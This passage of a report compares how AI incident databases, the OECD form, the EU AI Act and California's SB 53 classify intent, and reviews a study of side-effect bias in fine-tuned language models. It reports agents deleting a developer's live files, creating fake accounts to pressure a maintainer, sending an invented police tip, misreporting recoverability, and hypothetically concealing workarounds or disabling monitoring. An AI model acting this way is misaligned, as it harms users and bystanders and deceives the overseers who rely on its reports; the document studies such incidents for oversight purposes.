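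This definition makes every foreseen side effect intentional. An agent that sees live files in a folder and deletes the folder anyway expects to lose them, so the loss would be labeled intentional, although the Model Penal Code would class it as knowledge rather than purpose. Foreseen good side effects also count as intentional, whereas most people say the good side effect in the chairman story was not. The definition does not clearly cover recklessness. If an agent thinks its target might be real and attacks anyway, it does not exactly expect to harm anyone, but the harm is hardly unexpected either.

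Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, applied these labels automatically to incidents in the database. The table gives the counts and their shares of the 988 labelled incidents.

| Question | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it intentional? | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Who or what was the main cause? | AI | 699 | 71% |
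| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

At least 127 incidents must have both the "AI" and "intentional" labels, because 416 incidents are labeled intentional and only 289 have a cause other than AI. The AI Incident Database gives an AI that people intentionally programmed to deceive as an example of an intentional risk. In such a case, "AI" can refer to the machine's action and "intentional" to a person's plan, so the two labels together don't show that the AI system intended harm.

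The classifier put only 12 incidents under "other", which is surprisingly few because news reports often don't say what anyone expected. It labeled almost 99% of incidents "intentional" or "unintentional". The database's version of the definition is based on how the risk "is presented", so the label may depend on a journalist's wording. The classifier could label a report about a "rogue" agent differently from one about a faulty script, even if both describe the same deletion.

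The repository also has a category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their users or designers. Of the 261 incidents under AI safety and failures, 253 are classified as lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight for conflicting goals. But fewer than three quarters of the incidents in the database by March 2026 are labeled, so many of the newer accidents involving agents may be missing from these counts.

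A separate tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies about half of incidents as intentional, using a language-model pipeline built by a company called Arcola AI. The share could be higher because the incidents are newer or the classifier is different. Either way, it probably reflects fraud more than misbehaving agents, since malicious actors are the tracker's largest category and making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the AI systems in it.

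The tracker's developers say that their classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they give no figure. The claim covers the classifier as a whole, and agreement about intent could well be lower, because news reports usually contain much less information about what an agent expected than about what it damaged.

### The OECD's reporting form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has designed a standard form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. The framework is a template, so it includes no counts of intentional and unintentional incidents.

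One mandatory criterion on the reporting form is how the AI system relates to the incident. The system may have caused the harm directly, contributed to it or failed to act. The link can also be indirect, through overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, or failure to comply with the law. People can select more than one of these options.

The form mentions intent only in "intentional misuse", which again refers to people. It also puts misuse in the same category as overreliance, so it would classify a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system with an organisation that uses facial recognition to spy on people. The form counts an AI system as the direct cause only if the system malfunctioned or produced an erroneous output. An agent that broke into a company to complete its task would probably be put in that category too, even if it had behaved exactly as its training had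 shaped it to.

Two optional criteria are more useful for judging an agent: its level of autonomy and how investigators can reproduce the incident.

### When companies must report

Laws can require a company to report an incident without requiring anyone to decide whether the AI system meant to cause it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, as of July 2026.

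| Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? | Must the model have deceived anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: serious incident | Yes | No |
| California: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Yes, death or injury | No |
| California: a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | No |
| California: loss of control of a model | Yes, death or injury | No |
| California: deception that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased | Yes, the developer |

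The EU definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can lead to the harm directly or indirectly. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report anything else. Because the duty depends only on harm, companies must report a malfunction that kills someone, but a model deceiving its developer is not a serious incident if it causes no harm.

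Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that the EU reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. As of May 2026, the researchers found no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York with a duty to report AI incidents specifically.

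California's last category is the only one in the table that seems to depend on why a model misled someone, because the deception must serve "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. A false statement that happened to confuse a monitor would be a side effect, and the counterfactual test could in principle distinguish it from purposeful deception. The category excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

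The clause covers only deception of the developer. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to the police. Neither act fits the clause, because both misled outsiders. Mythos 5's reasoning trace also led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This comes closer to fitting the clause, but only if the model wrote the trace to mislead the monitor, and Anthropic's evidence points to biased reasoning instead. The law would also require a material increase in catastrophic risk.

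New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a clause on deception determines whether a company has to report an event before it causes harm. The new definition therefore covers some incidents that the earlier thresholds would have excluded.

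### One deletion, several labels

In the September deletion, Claude Code followed hidden links out of a test copy and emptied a developer's live folders. The table shows how far these schemes disagree on how to classify it. The last column gives the classifications if the agent had found the links and known where they led. All the classifications are based on the published definitions and are not official entries.

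| Scheme | As reported | If the agent had known |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, standard fields | An incident, with nothing about intent | The same |
| AI Incident Database, optional categories | Failure | Failure |
| CSET's mechanisms | AI failure, so unintentional | AI failure, so unintentional |
| MIT labels | AI, unintentional, lack of capability | AI, intentional, possibly conflicting goals |
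| OECD form | Direct cause, possibly with human error | The same |
| Model Penal Code, by analogy | Negligence at most | Knowledge |
| EU AI Act | Probably not serious enough to report | The same |
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |

If the agent had known what would happen, the same deletion would be intentional under the MIT definition, which depends on whether the outcome was expected. It would still be unintentional under CSET's, which depends on the kind of event. Both labels would be correct, so a researcher who combined the two sets without checking the definitions would get a meaningless total.

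The schemes also differ in how they record the human's part in the deletion as reported. The MIT labels require a single main cause. A coder who agreed with the Reddit commenters might choose "human", because the developer had no up-to-date backup and nothing on the computer enforced the limits. The OECD form can record both the agent's error and the operator's poor configuration, which fits the evidence better.

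Probably none of the reporting duties would apply, despite the loss of tens of thousands of files. Mandatory reports alone would therefore not cover the kind of accident that users of agents are most likely to encounter.

### Believing a harm was intentional makes it seem larger

Labelling an incident as intentional or accidental can affect the rest of its record. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes experiments by the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske. They had 55 people read about a man who caused a water shortage by diverting a river, either accidentally or on purpose. Participants briefly saw an itemised list of the damage and then estimated the total. The actual total was $2,862. Participants who thought the diversion was accidental gave an average estimate of $2,753, while those who thought it was intentional gave an average of $5,120, about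 79% too high.

In another of their experiments, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment reduced his employees' pay. Participants rated the harm 39% higher when they thought he had made the bad investment on purpose. The harm had no correct rating, and deliberately hurting one's employees might reasonably count as a worse harm. The river experiment is better evidence of a bias because the damage had a known price.

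The MIT tracker includes severity ratings and intent labels, and visitors can chart one against the other. If the same reader or program judges both, incidents judged intentional could get higher severity ratings for that reason alone. The bias could also enter earlier, when a victim who suspects malice describes the damage to a journalist. Counting deleted files or hours of lost work would reduce the problem, as would asking someone who has not seen any judgment of intent to rate the severity.

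### Language models show the side-effect effect too

Language models now do much of the sorting of incident records. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or marked them as out of scope. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a model decided which records from different databases described the same event. The MIT labels require a judgment of intent, which neither of these tasks did.

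Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether language models call bad side effects more intentional than good ones. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused their deaths intentionally. Each model answered 283 times per scenario, with some randomness in its word choice.

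They compared a pretrained version of each model, which had only learned to predict text, with a fine-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The human averages come from an earlier study by Zucchelli and others.

| | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
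| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Humans | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning produced a clear gap in all three models. A larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had a gap of 6.07, almost twice the human gap. Raimondi and colleagues link their results to other findings that language models often amplify human biases, but only Gemma exceeded the human gap. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models differed from people mostly in calling good side effects intentional more readily. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from 22 people who answered only 20 of the 80 scenarios.

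The researchers then tried to remove the effect without retraining. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. One layer at a time, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal values with the pretrained model's values for the same scenario, then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. At the layer where this worked best, the gap fell to 0.00 for Llama and Mistral and 0.03 for Gemma.

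Raimondi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the bias is in a small set of layers, but the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate individual layers. Replacing the values at one layer also undoes the fine-tuning of every earlier layer, because those values contain the results of all the layers before it. The patched models' test scores support this criticism, since the method seems to have removed some useful training along with the bias. Average accuracy across four standard tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained model's 43%.

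The experiment still gives reason to be careful with automatic labels. An incident database records only harms, so it has no good side effects for comparison. If a classifier labels harm intentional too often, the database will overstate the share of intentional incidents, and the labels won't reveal the error. High agreement with human experts won't reveal it either, since people have the same tendency.

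However, the bias may not carry over unchanged. The study used open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while one of the models in the OWASP study has 235 billion. A written definition might also reduce the bias. Under the MIT definition, Bill's killing of the babies is correctly labelled intentional because he expected it, and a foreseen benefit should get the same label. Developers could test their classifiers with pairs of invented reports that differ only in whether the side effect was good or bad.

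### Facts first, motives later

Several proposals postpone judgments about causes. Sidhu and colleagues include a report template whose main description should cover only observable behaviour, with suspected causes in a later field. Reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and can add to the report as an investigation continues. The template also covers the agent's autonomy and its connections to other software. The European Commission's draft template similarly leaves definitive causes to the final report.

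None of these forms was designed to determine whether an agent intended the harm it caused. Adding four fields would preserve most of the evidence about intent without asking the person reporting the incident to judge it.

| Fact to record | Where to find it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The scope people gave the agent | Instructions, permissions and sandbox settings | Separates a broken limit from a missing one |
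| Warnings the agent saw | File listings, error messages and notices in its log | Helps to separate knowledge and recklessness from negligence |
| Whether the harm served the task | The sequence of actions, and reruns where possible | Separates a means from a side effect |
| Whether the agent concealed the harm | Its messages, their timing and any changes to logs | Helps to show whether it was avoiding detection |

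The scope and the warnings can mostly be established from records. Determining whether the harm served the task may require a counterfactual test, so "unknown" will often be the right entry at first. Concealment can also be hard to establish. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore his database, but it could have said this either by mistake or to hide the damage. The form should therefore include what the agent said and when, and leave open whether it was lying.

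People worried about dangerous AI systems could object that leaving out intent hides the incidents that matter most. Suppose ten agents each work around a restriction and conceal it, causing little damage. If each case is recorded only as a "failure", a researcher searching the database will find ten minor faults and won't see what they have in common. Records based on harm would also miss attempts that fail altogether. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude a near miss if one of the system's own safeguards stopped it, so a blocked attempt to switch off monitoring might never be recorded as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

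This is a good reason to record concealment and broken limits even when nobody is harmed, but it gives less support for asking the first person who reports an incident to choose between "intentional" and "unintentional". If the four facts have their own searchable fields, researchers can find all ten agents without knowing what any of them intended.

A label for intent could still be added after investigators have examined the evidence. The database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy already marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and the same labels would work for intent. Under CSET's instructions on the AI Incident Database, annotators should record discrimination only on clear evidence and choose "unsure" when accounts conflict. Applying the same rule to intent would probably move far more than 12 incidents out of the two main categories.

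These classifications depend on someone keeping the logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving an agent's inputs, outputs and permissions, but acknowledge that this can conflict with users' privacy. When an agent deletes files on a personal computer, the log may contain the owner's documents and passwords, so the owner may have good reason not to share it.
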